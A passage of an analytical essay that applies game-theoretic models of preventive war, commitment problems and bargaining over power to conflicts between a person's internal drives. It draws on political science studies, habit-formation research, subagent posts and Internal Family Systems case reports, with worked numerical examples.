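The line-item veto lets a governor strike individual items from a budget the legislature has passed. By 1996, forty-three of the fifty American states had adopted it, usually because the legislature itself had proposed it. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Endogenous Budget Institutions and Political Insulation*, asks why a legislative majority would give up power over spending. One possible answer is insulation, in which fiscal conservatives who expect to be in the minority again soon might accept less control now in return for lower spending under their opponents.

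The study used records from the 1860s to 1994 showing when each state adopted the veto and which party controlled its legislature and governorship. It classified Democrats as the fiscal conservatives until 1912 and Republicans after that, because Republican legislatures spent more in the earlier period. It measured the conservatives' past strength by how many of the previous three legislatures they had controlled.

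When conservatives had a large enough majority to propose the veto, the predicted probability that a legislature would adopt it was

- 6 per cent if conservatives had historically been weak
- 3 per cent if their past strength was average
- 2 per cent if they had been strong.

Liberal majorities showed no such pattern, and their probability of adopting the veto was between 1 and 2 per cent. Neither conservative control by itself nor a recent rise in spending predicted adoption. No state that adopted the veto had later abolished it, so it was at least a durable way to bind later majorities.

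These results fit the insulation model, but the statistical support is modest. The p-values for the key combination of present control and past weakness were 0.05 and 0.07 in the two main versions of the analysis, both from one-sided tests in the predicted direction. Many states also adopted the veto while rewriting their whole constitution, so it may have been part of a larger bargain, although the result held without those states.

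The evidence about drives is only indirect. A frightened man may have only an afternoon and a telephone to work with, while legislators can study election results and hire lawyers to draft an amendment.

### A calculation with two situations

The next case applies Powell's and Krainin's reasoning to drives, though neither of them works it out. As in the running example, a struggle destroys a fifth of all benefits, δ is 0.96 and the total to be divided is 25. R's chance of winning is 0.2 in the first situation and 0.8 in the second, and the first changes to the second with probability q each year. For the motorcyclist, R could be his fear, and q the chance of a near miss. The outcome of a struggle is permanent, whichever situation follows.

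In the first situation D can secure 16 by striking. In the second, R will be able to secure 16. To compare the two claims, we need to know what a benefit that starts with the first change is worth today. Call this expected discount E. Next year the change has either happened, with probability q, or the drives are back where they started. So

E = δ[q + (1 − q)E]

which gives

**E = δq / (1 − δ + δq)**

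Any plan without a struggle must give R at least 16 from the first change onwards, which is worth 16E today. Conflict is certain if the two claims add up to more than the total:

16 + 16E > 25

This requires E to be above 0.5625. With δ = 0.96, that means q > 0.054, or more than roughly one change every 19 years.

| Chance of change each year, q | Average wait | Expected discount, E | Sum of the two claims |
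|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 years | 0.32 | 21.2 |
| 0.05 | 20 years | 0.55 | 24.7 |
| 0.06 | 17 years | 0.59 | 25.4 |
| 0.10 | 10 years | 0.71 | 27.3 |
| 0.50 | 2 years | 0.92 | 30.8 |

A change on a known date must be no more than 14 years away for the claims to exceed the total today. The average wait can be longer if the date is uncertain, because the change might come early and discounting gives the early years more weight.

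Uncertainty also affects when D strikes. If the Russian knows when he will inherit, his socialism can wait until the year before to strike. If the change comes at random, D can't tell which year is the last before it. D faces the same choice every year until the change happens, so if it has reason to strike at all, it has reason to strike immediately.

The chance of returning to the first situation doesn't appear in the formula, because R can settle the matter as soon as it becomes strong. But the same calculation with the roles reversed shows that R has reason to strike in the second situation if that chance is above 0.054 a year.

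Suppose the second situation arises once in 50 years on average and lasts about two years. While D is ahead, the claims add up to only 21.2, which is not enough to make conflict certain. Once R is ahead, they add up to 30.8, so R strikes. The drive that is rarely strong therefore starts the conflict, as in the insulation model.

D can anticipate this. If the first change will bring a struggle, D can then expect only 0.2 × 0.8 × 25 = 4, instead of the 9 it might have kept in a peaceful settlement. D therefore strikes first when q is above about 0.031, or one change in 32 years, rather than 0.054. At one change in 50 years, D still does better to wait. So a cautious man may be right to leave a rare impulse alone even if he knows it will one day do something irreversible.

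When situations change several times a day, discounting between changes hardly matters. Conflict is then certain if the two drives' chances of winning, each measured when that drive is strongest, add up to more than 1/(1 − d). In this example the threshold is 1.25 and the chances add up to 1.6. If the dieter and his appetite could each permanently disable the other at this value of d, the first to have the advantage would strike.

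### When suppression ends with the situation

Most effects that hunger and a diet can have on each other are temporary. The man might eat everything in the fridge at midnight, but his wish to lose weight returns after the meal. So in the next version of the example, a struggle decides only how the current year's income is divided. Each situation is equally likely every year.

A struggle now gives the stronger drive 0.64 and the weaker one 0.16. Each drive is equally likely to be the stronger one in any later year, so fighting would then give it an average of 0.4 a year. A drive's lock-in payoff is 0.64 + 0.4 × 24 = 10.24 when it is stronger and 0.16 + 0.4 × 24 = 9.76 when it is weaker. The situation changes this payoff by less than half a year's income. When suppression was permanent, a struggle was worth 16 to the stronger drive and 4 to the weaker one.

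If D is stronger now, its claim is 10.24, and R's expected claim from next year is worth 0.96 × 10 = 9.6 today. The two claims total 19.84, well below 25, so a peaceful agreement is possible.

Powell checked the case of constant power, which is a *repeated game*, meaning that the parties play the same game every period. Their lock-in payoffs never shift, and they can always sustain an efficient agreement if they are patient enough. The two-situation example is not strictly a repeated game, because the same drive isn't always the stronger one, but the future after each year is the same.

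Suppose the drives agree to split the income equally every year and to struggle every year if either breaks the agreement. The stronger drive could gain 0.64 − 0.5 = 0.14 by striking now, but from next year on it would get an average of 0.4 a year instead of 0.5. Restraint is the better choice if

0.1 × δ/(1 − δ) > 0.14

which holds when δ is above about 0.58. At 0.96, the later losses are worth 2.4, far more than the immediate gain.

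An agreement is possible even if one drive is rarely stronger. If R is stronger in only one year in ten, fighting gives it an average of about 0.21 a year and gives D about 0.59. A fixed share of 0.3 for R and 0.7 for D leaves both better off. Restraint failed in the similar case with two parties because it had to give them equal payoffs, whereas these drives can agree on unequal shares.

Restraint is possible in such cases but not guaranteed. A man can spend years alternating between strict diets and midnight feasts because each drive expects the other to take whatever it can. If Ainslie is right about self-prediction, the prospect of further lapses can deter a lapse in place of punishment by the other drive.

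The drive to eat and the drive to diet might agree on three proper meals a day and nothing after nine in the evening. The drive to eat gives up midnight feasts, and the drive to diet gives up skipping breakfast. Either could do better on a particular day by breaking the agreement, but they will face each other again the next day on much the same terms, unless one finds a way to remove the other for good.

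## Testing a drive that grows stronger each time it is obeyed

So far, R's influence has changed for reasons outside the bargain, such as an inheritance or the approach of a meal. But giving in to an urge can also strengthen it. Suppose a woman spends half her evenings reading and the other half watching television. If she watches a little more this season, she may find it harder to pick up a book next season. Here D is the wish to read and R is the wish to watch, and any concession D makes also weakens it in later bargaining.

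States face this problem when they bargain over land with military value. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, shows that the threatened side usually does not fight over the first piece of land, even though its rival cannot promise to stop there.

### Losing everything without a fight

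In Fearon's model, one side demands a share of the benefits in each period, and the other accepts or fights. Here R makes the demands and D responds. R's chance of winning a fight, p(x), depends on the share x it held in the previous period. D therefore faces the old odds if it fights at once, but R will be stronger next period if D accepts. A fight reduces D's payoff by a one-off amount c, and the winner takes all the benefits from then on.

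R does best to demand as much as D will accept without a fight. If R's old share is x, its new share x′ satisfies

(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c = (1 − x′) + δ[(1 − p(x′))/(1 − δ) − c]

The left side is what D gets by fighting now. The right side is what D keeps this period plus the discounted value of fighting next period at worse odds.

In the simplest case p(x) = x, so a drive with half of the benefits has an even chance of winning. The equation then reduces to

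**x′ = x + c(1 − δ)²**

With δ at 0.9 and c at 1, R gains 0.01 per period. If a period is a season of about ninety evenings, the woman gives up roughly one more evening of reading each season.

At the start, fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to D. If D yields, it keeps 0.49 this season, and a fight next season will be worth 0.49 × 10 − 1 = 3.9, which is worth 3.51 today. The total is again 4. By yielding, D permanently loses a hundredth of the benefits, which is worth 0.1, but delays the cost of fighting by a season, which saves 0.1. The same calculation applies next season, so D yields again.

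At this rate D would go from half of the benefits to nothing in fifty seasons. It gets there a little sooner because, once it has only a tenth left, a fight is worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to it, so it loses nothing by giving up the rest at once. The woman therefore stops reading in the forty-first season, after about ten years in which she never had a good enough reason to resist.

If R's strength did not depend on its share, R could demand 0.6 immediately and stay there, which would also be worth 4 to D. Because D knows that concessions strengthen R, it concedes less at first, 0.01 instead of 0.1. But R still reaches 0.6 after ten seasons and then continues to rise.

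A patient D had reason to fight over many slow rises that would happen whatever the drives did. Here R chooses the size of each step, and it takes smaller steps when D is more patient. With δ at 0.99, R can take only 0.0001 per period. Fearon proves more generally that the drives never fight if they can divide the benefits as finely as they like, neither likes risk, and small concessions cause only small changes in strength. R can then always find a demand that D will barely accept, and R prefers this to a wasteful struggle.

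D's complete loss depends partly on the damage from a struggle being one-off. If a struggle instead destroys a fifth of all benefits and δ is 0.96, as in the running example, then by the same reasoning R can take about 1 per cent of D's remaining share each year. D's share halves in about seventy years but never reaches zero, because D has less to lose in a struggle as its share shrinks.

### When the concessions stop

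R does not always end up with everything. Fearon also considers cases in which strength responds more or less sharply to a change in shares:

p(x) = 0.5 + b(x − 0.5)

An extra hundredth of the benefits adds less than a hundredth to R's chance of winning if b is below 1, and more than a hundredth if b is above 1, until the chance reaches 1. The table shows R's share when it starts at 0.5, with c still at 1 and δ at 0.9.

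| Response of strength to share | After 10 seasons | After 20 | After 30 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (b = 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Proportional (b = 1) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Strong (b = 2) | 0.57 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |

With a weak response, R can take no more than 0.7. Its chance of winning is then 0.6, so a fight is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to D, the same as keeping 0.3 for good. If R had started with 0.9, D would have had reason to fight, and R would have had to lower its share until it reached the same 0.7.

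With a strong response, R advances more slowly at first, because D has more to lose from each concession, but R takes everything by the twenty-third season. The starting point also matters much more. R ends up with everything if it starts at 0.41, but if it starts at 0.39 it has to keep conceding until it has only a tenth. Two people with almost the same balance between reading and television could therefore end up with opposite habits.

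Fearon shows that the outcome is much the same whichever side makes the demands if the response is weak or strong, but depends on which side makes them if the response is proportional. In the proportional case, if D made the demands, R would be the one to lose a little every season.

### Concessions that change a lot at once

The peace breaks down when a small concession causes a jump in strength. Fearon imagines two states with a river between their capitals. As long as each holds its own bank, both are fairly safe, but a state that gives up even a strip of its bank lets the enemy's army cross the river.

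Suppose R has 0.3 of the benefits and a 0.5 chance of winning a fight, and that even the smallest further concession will raise that chance to 0.6. If fighting reduces R's payoff by 1, a fight is worth 4 to R and its present share only 3, so R will fight unless it gets more. D gets 4 by fighting now. If D makes the smallest possible concession, it gets about 0.7 this period and then faces a fight worth 3, for a total of about 0.7 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.4. D therefore refuses, and the drives fight. Without the jump in R's chance of winning, the concession would have been worth about 4.3 to D.

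A jump of 0.034 would have been enough to cause conflict here, and with δ at 0.99, just over 0.002 would be enough. Yielding gives D one more peaceful period, but the worse odds affect every period after that. The more patient D is, the less that one period matters, so for a very patient D almost any jump leads to conflict.

A jump causes a fight only if one side already prefers fighting to its present share. Suppose R has 0.3 of the benefits, worth 3, and only a 0.3 chance of winning a struggle. Fighting would get it 2, so when D refuses to give up any more, R accepts its present share. The jump then protects D, which would otherwise have kept yielding.

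Steps that are too large have the same effect. Suppose the woman only watches whole series, each of which would take up another twentieth of her evenings. Giving way to one more series is worth 3.6 to D and fighting is worth 4, so D does not give way and the evenings stay evenly divided. A long series may therefore be less of a risk to her than an extra ten minutes a night.

Powell doubts that very small jumps in military strength cause many wars, because rivers and mountains are everywhere and such jumps should therefore be common. If fighting destroys a fraction d of all benefits, as Powell prefers to assume, the result depends on who sets the terms.

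If R sets the terms, any jump is still enough to make D fight when both drives are very patient, because R leaves D only what D could get by fighting, and D has nothing to offset the fall in its odds. If D sets the terms, it keeps what the drives save by not fighting, so a very patient D fights only if the jump is larger than d/(1 − d), or 0.25 when d is 0.2. This is the same threshold as for a sudden inheritance.

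Suppose a man has never gambled, and d is 0.2 and δ is 0.96, as in the running example. His wish to gamble has a 0.2 chance of winning a struggle, so barring himself from every casino is worth 16 to his caution. The next table shows what peace would be worth to D if a single casino visit permanently raised that chance.

| R's chance after the first visit | Peace, if D sets the terms | Peace, if R sets the terms |
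|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.24 | 14.44 |
| 0.5 | 15.40 | 10.60 |

If the chance would rise to 0.5, D has reason to bar him from going in at all. If it would rise only to 0.3, D can allow a visit as long as the man can still set firm limits afterwards.

Believing that a rival's power will jump suddenly may be enough to cause the conflict. The political scientist Harrison Wagner suggested to Fearon that people may think they have a chance with what they hold now but would face certain defeat after one more concession, rather than thinking in smooth probabilities. A recovering alcoholic who believes that one drink will lead to ten is thinking this way. He has reason to refuse the first drink almost no matter how hard that is, even if his craving would in fact grow only gradually.

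### How habits grow

Research on habits offers some evidence about whether real urges grow smoothly. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers to choose a healthy behaviour, such as eating fruit with lunch, and repeat it every day for twelve weeks. The volunteers regularly rated statements such as "I do without thinking", which gave a score for automaticity between 0 and 42. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's scores:

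score = L − Ge^(−ht)

Here L is the level at which the habit settles, G is the total gain, h is the speed and t is the number of days. The median values were 35 for L, 30 for G and 0.042 for h. For someone with these values, the first day adds about 1.2 points, the thirtieth about 0.4 and the sixtieth about 0.1. Even at the highest speed in the sample, 0.17, the first day would add less than 5 of the 30 points. The median time to reach 95 per cent of the final level was 66 days, but individual times ranged from 18 to 254.

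This looks much more like Fearon's smooth case than like a jump. However, the curve fitted well for only 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data. *HabitWalk*, a later study of walking habits, notes that researchers have typically chosen the shape of the curve in advance. A smooth formula would also blur any real jump. In *The Shape of Habits*, de Wit, Bieleke and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment with 800 people in four countries and also test an S-shaped curve, in which a habit grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. On such a curve, the first few concessions would give little warning of how much later ones would strengthen the habit.

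Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024) reviewed 20 studies with 2,601 participants in *Time to Form a Habit*. Habit scores generally rose, and individual times to form a habit ranged from 4 to 335 days. The reviewers rated eleven of the studies as having a high risk of bias. They included only studies of people building healthy habits, not giving up harmful ones, so the review provides little evidence about cravings that another drive is resisting.

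None of these studies measured how a first cigarette, bet or dose of a drug affects later behaviour. The man at the casino door is therefore a hypothetical case, and the slow growth of a fruit-eating habit is not evidence that his first visit would be harmless.

An automaticity score also doesn't measure how likely a drive is to win a struggle. One of the statements, "I would find hard not to do", comes close, but most describe acting without thought. A man may lock his front door automatically and still easily leave it unlocked when a friend is on the way. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to produce habits experimentally, which is another reason for caution about how much power repetition alone gives a drive.

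In Fearon's model, R's strength depends on its current share, so R stops getting stronger if that share stops growing. A habit, however, grows stronger with accumulated repetition. Lally's volunteers did the same thing once a day, and their scores kept rising for weeks. If an urge works like this, D cannot stop it from growing just by refusing further concessions. Someone who keeps to exactly one cigarette a day may have a stronger craving in the second month than in the first, and the tests for a slow rise would then apply.

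He would also gain little by skipping a single day. When Lally's volunteers missed a day, their scores fell by an average of only 0.29 points, and after they resumed, the habit kept growing much as before.

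## Choosing an arrangement that removes the reason to suppress

If the young Russian inherits everything in one year, his socialism (D) can secure 16 by striking now, and from next year his wish to keep the land (R) can secure an amount worth 15.36 today. Together, these claims exceed the total of 25 by 6.36. An arrangement that keeps the peace has to close that gap by reducing R's later claim, reducing D's present one, or holding R to a promise it would otherwise break.

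### Limiting the rise

A rising party may have good reason to limit its own growth. Fearon points out that a state can gain by giving away some sources of its new strength, because this may save it from attack. He sees an example in the old European custom of compensation, in which the powers expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too.

In the running example, if such a limit stops R's chance of winning next year at about 0.47 instead of letting it rise to 0.8, R's later claim is worth 9 today. This and D's claim of 16 add up to exactly 25, so D no longer gains by striking. R gives up more than half of its rise but gets 9 instead of the 4 it could expect from a struggle this year. Growing further would not bring R more than 9 in peace, because D would strike rather than accept less than 16. If R will set the terms after the rise, it has to stop much earlier, at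 about 0.22.

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why rising states don't always prevent wars in this way. He starts with a two-period model in which the parties divide only territory, and a large enough shift in power leads to war. He then lets each offer also cover the military resources that determine who would win a war in the next period. In this version the parties never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. The rising side doesn't need to promise restraint, because it will be too weak to demand more. Chadefaux concludes that a shift in power between two states is not enough to explain war.

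Chadefaux also gives historical examples. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than it looks, because a state that expects its growth to provoke conflict may quietly decide not to grow, without a treaty that historians could find.

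The military resources Chadefaux describes affect who would win but are not enjoyable in themselves. The Russian could look for something similar, such as the right to appoint the manager who pays out the estates' income. If he permanently gives this right to the village council before he inherits, he may still receive a good income but will find it harder to take all of it.

### When a drive cannot limit itself

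Some sources of strength are impossible to hand over. Chadefaux mentions morale, training and knowledge. Similarly, the Russian cannot give the village council his future indifference to his ideals. Chadefaux thinks this difficulty is less serious than it seems, because such strengths usually work together with material ones. He suggests modelling power as M^α × I^(1−α), where M is material strength and I is immaterial strength. Suppose both are 0.8 for R next year and α is one half, so that R's chance of winning is 0.8. R can lower this to 0.47 by reducing M alone to about 0.27. The Russian would therefore have to give up more legal control to make up for the ideals he expects to lose.

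Strength may also come in large units, like a state's first nuclear weapon. Suppose a man's wish to drink and his wish to stay sober are evenly matched today, and he has to choose between a job in a bar and a job where any drinking means dismissal. The bar job would raise the chance that his wish to drink wins from 0.5 to 0.8, and the other job would lower it to 0.1. With d at 0.2 and δ at 0.96, a shift of more than about 0.28 makes conflict certain. Whichever job he is about to take, the drive it would weaken has reason to strike. A job halfway between the two would give neither drive that reason.

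The limit also has to last. A country that scraps its warships can build new ones if its economy keeps growing, and a woman who cancels a streaming subscription to protect her reading time can renew it in a minute. Chadefaux contrasts naval treaties with the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951, which put the French and German coal and steel industries, which both countries would need for a war, under a common authority. Its founders wanted to control the sources of future strength as well as the weapons.

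The problem is harder when the benefits themselves are a source of power, as with the woman whose wish to watch television grows the more she watches. Fearon found that gradual concessions prevent fighting in such cases, but he assumed that both parties were equally patient. Chadefaux shows that they may fight if one cares less about the future than the other.

Suppose that only two seasons matter and that reading and television have an even chance of winning now. Each loses 0.1 once if they fight, and television's chance of winning next season will be four times its share of evenings this season, up to certainty. If the wish to read gives both seasons equal weight, it can accept at most a 0.2 share for television this season, because television will then be able to demand 0.9 next season. If the wish to watch also weights the seasons equally, it accepts, since 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 is more than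 the 0.9 it could get by fighting. If it cares only about this season, it will fight for anything less than 0.4, and no division satisfies both. The wish to watch must give next season at least half as much weight as this one for peace to be possible.

This is a serious limitation for drives, because the ones people most want to restrain are often short-sighted. Offering a craving a better position next year in return for moderation now is unlikely to work.

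Chadefaux adds two political obstacles. The first is that a state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against the others. Similarly, if the woman gives away her television to protect her reading, her wish for an evening on the sofa also becomes weaker against her wish to please a boss who sends emails at nine. The wish for the sofa might then do better if she keeps the television, even at the risk of a struggle with reading. The second obstacle is a change of leader, since a successor who values weapons for their own sake may rebuild them. The nearest counterpart in a person is a drive whose goal changes. The Russian may at first want the land only for a comfortable life, and later come to enjoy having power over the village.

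### Keeping the power to resist

The problem arises because R cannot promise restraint and, as Fearon remarked, D cannot bind itself to fight later. In the running example, enabling D to bind itself is enough to solve the problem if R's chance of winning will rise to no more than about 0.47.

Carrying out a threat to fight would hurt D as well as R. Suppose R's chance will rise to 0.4. D could then threaten to fight for anything less than 0.68 of the income, which is the most R would give up to avoid a fight. But a fight would bring D only 0.48 a year. If R ignores the threat and offers 0.5, D does better by accepting, so R has no reason to believe the threat.

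An automatic penalty can solve this. The young man could leave a signed deed of gift for the land with a bank, with irrevocable instructions to register it if he ever takes more than a third of the income. The penalty would still apply if his socialism had weakened by the time he was forty, so that drive doesn't need to make him give the land away today. Both drives avoid a struggle as long as the older man keeps to the limit.

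For a rise to 0.8, the threat alone is too weak, because R would rather fight than accept what D needs. D then has to keep enough of its actual strength to have at least a 0.53 chance next year. The Russian might arrange to live in the village, stay close to his socialist friends and require his wife's consent for large withdrawals. These measures lower the same term that R would lower by limiting itself, but D can take them without R's cooperation. They fail if they wear off, which can happen if his friends move away or his wife comes to like the income as much as he does.

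### Making suppression costlier

Another approach is to raise d, the share of future benefits that a struggle destroys. With a jump from 0.2 to 0.8, the one-step test stops guaranteeing conflict once d exceeds about 0.36. The Russian could merge the estate, the village school and the mill into one business, so that a lawsuit over the land would ruin all three.

The effect of raising the cost of a struggle depends heavily on whether D or R starts it. The next table separates the cost of a struggle that D starts now from the cost of one that R starts next year. When only one cost changes, the other stays at 0.2.

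| Struggle that becomes costlier | Share it must destroy | Most that D can then have in peace |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.36 | 12.76 |
| Only D's, now | 0.52 | 9.64 |
| Only R's, next year | 0.53 | 16.00 |

All three arrangements can prevent the conflict, but they treat D differently. If only D's struggle becomes more destructive, D doesn't strike because it has lost its best option, and R can still take most of the income next year. For example, a friend could prevent the conflict by persuading the young man that a quarrel with his family would be unbearable, but his socialism would lose out. If only R's later struggle becomes more destructive, D keeps everything it could have won by striking. A person who wants a fair settlement should therefore look for ways to make the stronger drive's later struggle more destructive.

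Making suppression harder also has disadvantages. If a struggle breaks out anyway, perhaps because one drive misjudges the other, it may do more damage. Someone may also find an easier way to suppress a drive. For example, a gambler who once had to visit every casino in the country to bar himself might now be able to do it with a single form.

The design of the mind may already make some kinds of suppression difficult. Kaj Sotala's post *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who kept himself awake to work by imagining that a rival professor was about to solve the same problem. Minsky needed this trick because his wish to work could not turn off sleep directly. If it could, he argues, he would soon wear out his body, so evolution must have removed the direct connections. He thinks we would not survive a day if any part of the mind could "seize and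 hold control over all the rest".

This is a conjecture about evolution, but it fits the fact that people cannot decide to stop being hungry. In the model, it would mean that neither drive has much of a lock-in payoff, which leaves a large surplus to bargain over. The protection does not extend to methods that evolution, on Minsky's account, could not have anticipated. For example, a man who cannot switch off his wish to keep the land can still instruct a lawyer to act against it.

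### When the rise is chosen and visible

The Russian's inheritance will come whatever he does, but some drives grow because a person takes a particular step, such as opening a betting account. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in military power come from deliberate investment. If a rival can see the investment before it takes effect, the threat of preventive war deters the rising state from arming, so the rival has no reason to attack. On this account, conflict requires uncertainty, because a state that can arm in secret may hope to shift the balance of power before its rival can react.

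In the running example, suppose R's chance of winning stays at 0.2 unless the man takes a step that will raise it to 0.8 next year. Until he takes it, the drives share the income, and R's quarter is worth 6.25 to it. If D notices the step, D does better to strike, and R can expect only 4. R therefore has no reason to favor a step that D is sure to see.

If D misses it, R can expect 0.25 this year and a claim worth 15.36 today, a total of 15.61. R does better by gambling unless D notices at least about 81 per cent of the time, so fairly good self-observation may fail to deter a drive with a lot to gain. The man might open the betting account "only to look at the odds", and his caution would not recognise this as a first step.

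Debs and Monteiro's most troubling result is that a state that knows it could fail to detect another state's investment in arms may attack on ambiguous evidence. The more effective its attack would be, the more likely it is to attack a state that isn't arming at all. They illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

In the example, peace is worth 18.75 to D if R isn't preparing to grow, but only 9.39 if R is doing so in secret. Striking is worth 16, so D should strike once it thinks the chance of secret preparation is about 29 per cent. If D had a cleaner method that destroyed only a tenth of the benefits, striking would be worth 18 and the threshold would fall to 8 per cent. A man who can bar himself from gambling with one click may therefore do so because of a passing thought, even if his wish to gamble was never going to grow.

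Openness can protect both drives here. If he asks his bank to tell his wife about any payment to a bookmaker, his caution no longer has to rest on guesswork. In the grand bargain of Frendem and colleagues, the rising side stops partway through a visible build-up in return for a generous share, whereas here the rise doesn't begin. Neither arrangement helps with changes that nobody chooses, such as ageing.

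### Contracts between subagents

All the arrangements so far change what the drives could win. A binding promise would change only what R can offer, not the drives' strengths. If R could bind itself to take a quarter of the income permanently, peace would be worth 18.75 to D and the inheritance would not matter.

*Why Not Subagents?*, a post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that the parts of an agent have a strong incentive to make such contracts. In its main example, John and David have to share a pizza and are sometimes offered a different kind in exchange. Either can veto an exchange. They rate the toppings as follows.

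| Topping | Value to John | Value to David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John will veto a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto a switch from anchovy to pepperoni, yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They can therefore agree in advance that John will allow the first switch and David the second. One switch may come up much more often than the other, which would make the deal unfair. They can correct for this by drawing random numbers when they sign, so that each veto lapses only with a certain probability. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, and sometimes get pepperoni when they would have had mushroom. If pepperoni replaces mushroom one time in ten, each gains 0.1 on average.

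Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with several subagents will tend to become one with a single consistent set of preferences. They list some difficulties: the subagents may disagree about which offers are likely, their valuations may change over time, and bargaining may break down.

The post assumes away the main difficulty for rising and declining drives, which is that one side may gain by breaking the contract after the other has kept it. Suppose John has kept his side and the pizza now has anchovy on it. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni, so when someone offers pepperoni, he would gain by using the veto he gave up. John has nothing left to withhold, which is the same problem the young Russian faces.

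If signing the contract changes David's preferences so that he no longer wants to use his veto, the contract needs no further enforcement. The post treats self-modification as one way of carrying out a contract, and suggests that a designer or a training process might make the change. This is easier to imagine for a computer program than for a person. People make contracts with themselves, but Minsky observes that when we offer ourselves rewards for working, we often break the bargain and then have to offer a larger reward.

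### Trusting one's later selves

Ngo hopes that self-trust can make such promises binding, and in *Coalitional agency* he supports this with an argument from symmetry. If I break my past self's commitments, my future self may break mine too. Many agents might therefore settle on keeping commitments as a *Schelling point*, a solution that parties choose without discussion because each expects the others to choose it.

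The older landowner may have projects of his own, such as protecting an oak wood from felling for eighty years. If he breaks the promise to the peasants, he has less reason to think that he will still protect the oaks when he is seventy and short of money. The prospect of losing this trust in himself would then give him a reason to keep the promise.

In the running example, the fine has to be large. To keep D from striking, R has to accept no more than 0.375 of the income from next year on, even if D gets all of this year's. R could get 0.64 by a struggle, so keeping the promise means giving up 0.265 a year, or about 6.6 years' income in total. For the fine to work, R, the drive that wants to keep the estates, must value the man's trust in himself at more than that.

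Ngo thinks later selves can usually honour the wishes of past selves without giving up much, because they know more and have more resources. A man who has since made a fortune in railways could give the peasants their share with little regret. Ngo also worries about mistaken promises that would take a lot to keep. That worry would apply if the young man had promised the income to a commune whose treasurer steals most of it, in which case the older man might well stop paying.

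D doesn't need to be certain that R will keep the deal. If the deal gives R a quarter of the income, and the risk is that R will break it next year, D does better to wait as long as it is at least 71 per cent confident that R won't. A person with a good record of keeping difficult resolutions might reasonably be that confident. Someone who has broken most of them would need a lawyer to make the deal binding.

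### The limits of repeated dealing

Repetition often makes promises more reliable, since a party that cheats today can expect to suffer for it later. Drives that keep taking turns in control can therefore practise mutual restraint. Fearon explains that repetition does not help his two gunslingers, because the one who keeps his promise may be dead before he can respond. This makes *tit-for-tat*, the strategy of cooperating until the other side cheats and then cheating in return, useless to him. Making the future longer or more important doesn't change this.

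The same applies to a drive that its rival can remove for good. If R tears up the agreement and sells the land, D cannot punish it later, because D no longer has any influence. Self-trust is a partial exception. The man's other projects also depend on his reliability, so breaking the promise can harm them even after his socialism is gone. The gunslingers would be in a similar position if the whole town refused to do business with a man who shot people in the back.

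Fearon also shows that peace becomes impossible when the advantage of moving first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of fighting. If a struggle destroys a fraction d of all benefits, the same reasoning gives a limit of d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 in the running example. Suppose R has a 0.6 chance of winning if it moves first but only 0.3 if D does. The difference of 0.3 exceeds the limit, so no division can stop both from wanting to move first, even if neither is growing.

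Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has by itself caused many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about this advantage, they did not reason that one side would attack no matter how the dispute was settled. He thinks the advantage mostly makes other causes of war worse by leaving fewer agreements that both sides would keep.

States sometimes reduce the danger by pulling their troops back. Chadefaux mentions that the French prime minister ordered a withdrawal of ten kilometres along the whole German border on 30 July 1914. A waiting period can reduce the same danger between drives. If the frightened motorcyclist may not sell his motorcycle until a month after he decides to, a single afternoon when fear controls his decisions is no longer enough to make him sell it. For the same reason, he should have to wait a month before buying a faster one.

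### Agreements between parts in therapy

Some psychotherapists try to negotiate such agreements directly. Those who practice Internal Family Systems therapy (IFS) treat the mind as a collection of *parts*. Some parts, called protectors, keep more vulnerable ones out of awareness. IFS therapists also assume that there is a calm and compassionate core, the *Self*, that can lead the parts.

*Moving From Acceptance Toward Transformation With Internal Family Systems Therapy (IFS)* (Schwartz, 2013) describes a client named Ann who hates her own shyness. Schwartz, the founder of IFS, has her ask the hostile part what it fears would happen if it stepped back. It replies that the shyness "would take over even more" and that she would never go out, which is very close to a preventive motive. Schwartz has Ann reassure the part rather than ask it to surrender. She tells it that the aim is to make the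 shyness less frightened without letting it take over, and that they will come back afterwards to hear the hostile part's views.

The feared part can also make a promise. According to a handout from the ATTC Network (2022), once parts begin to trust the Self, a person can ask them not to overwhelm the inner system. In Schwartz's longer case, a man named Will has run up debts through an obsession with sports memorabilia. The part behind it fears that without the obsession, Will would be overwhelmed by grief for his father, who died when Will was thirteen. Schwartz and Will spend several sessions getting this part's permission before they approach the grief. Later the part says it cannot relax yet because it is still protecting him from other parts.

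*The Session*, another case report, describes similarly cautious agreements. One protector has been silencing a guilty memory because it fears the memory would set off suicidal thoughts. After the session it feels better but keeps its role for now. The part that had urged suicide agrees to stop while the patient tries to care for the vulnerable part it was shielding. According to the report, the suicidal thoughts did not return.

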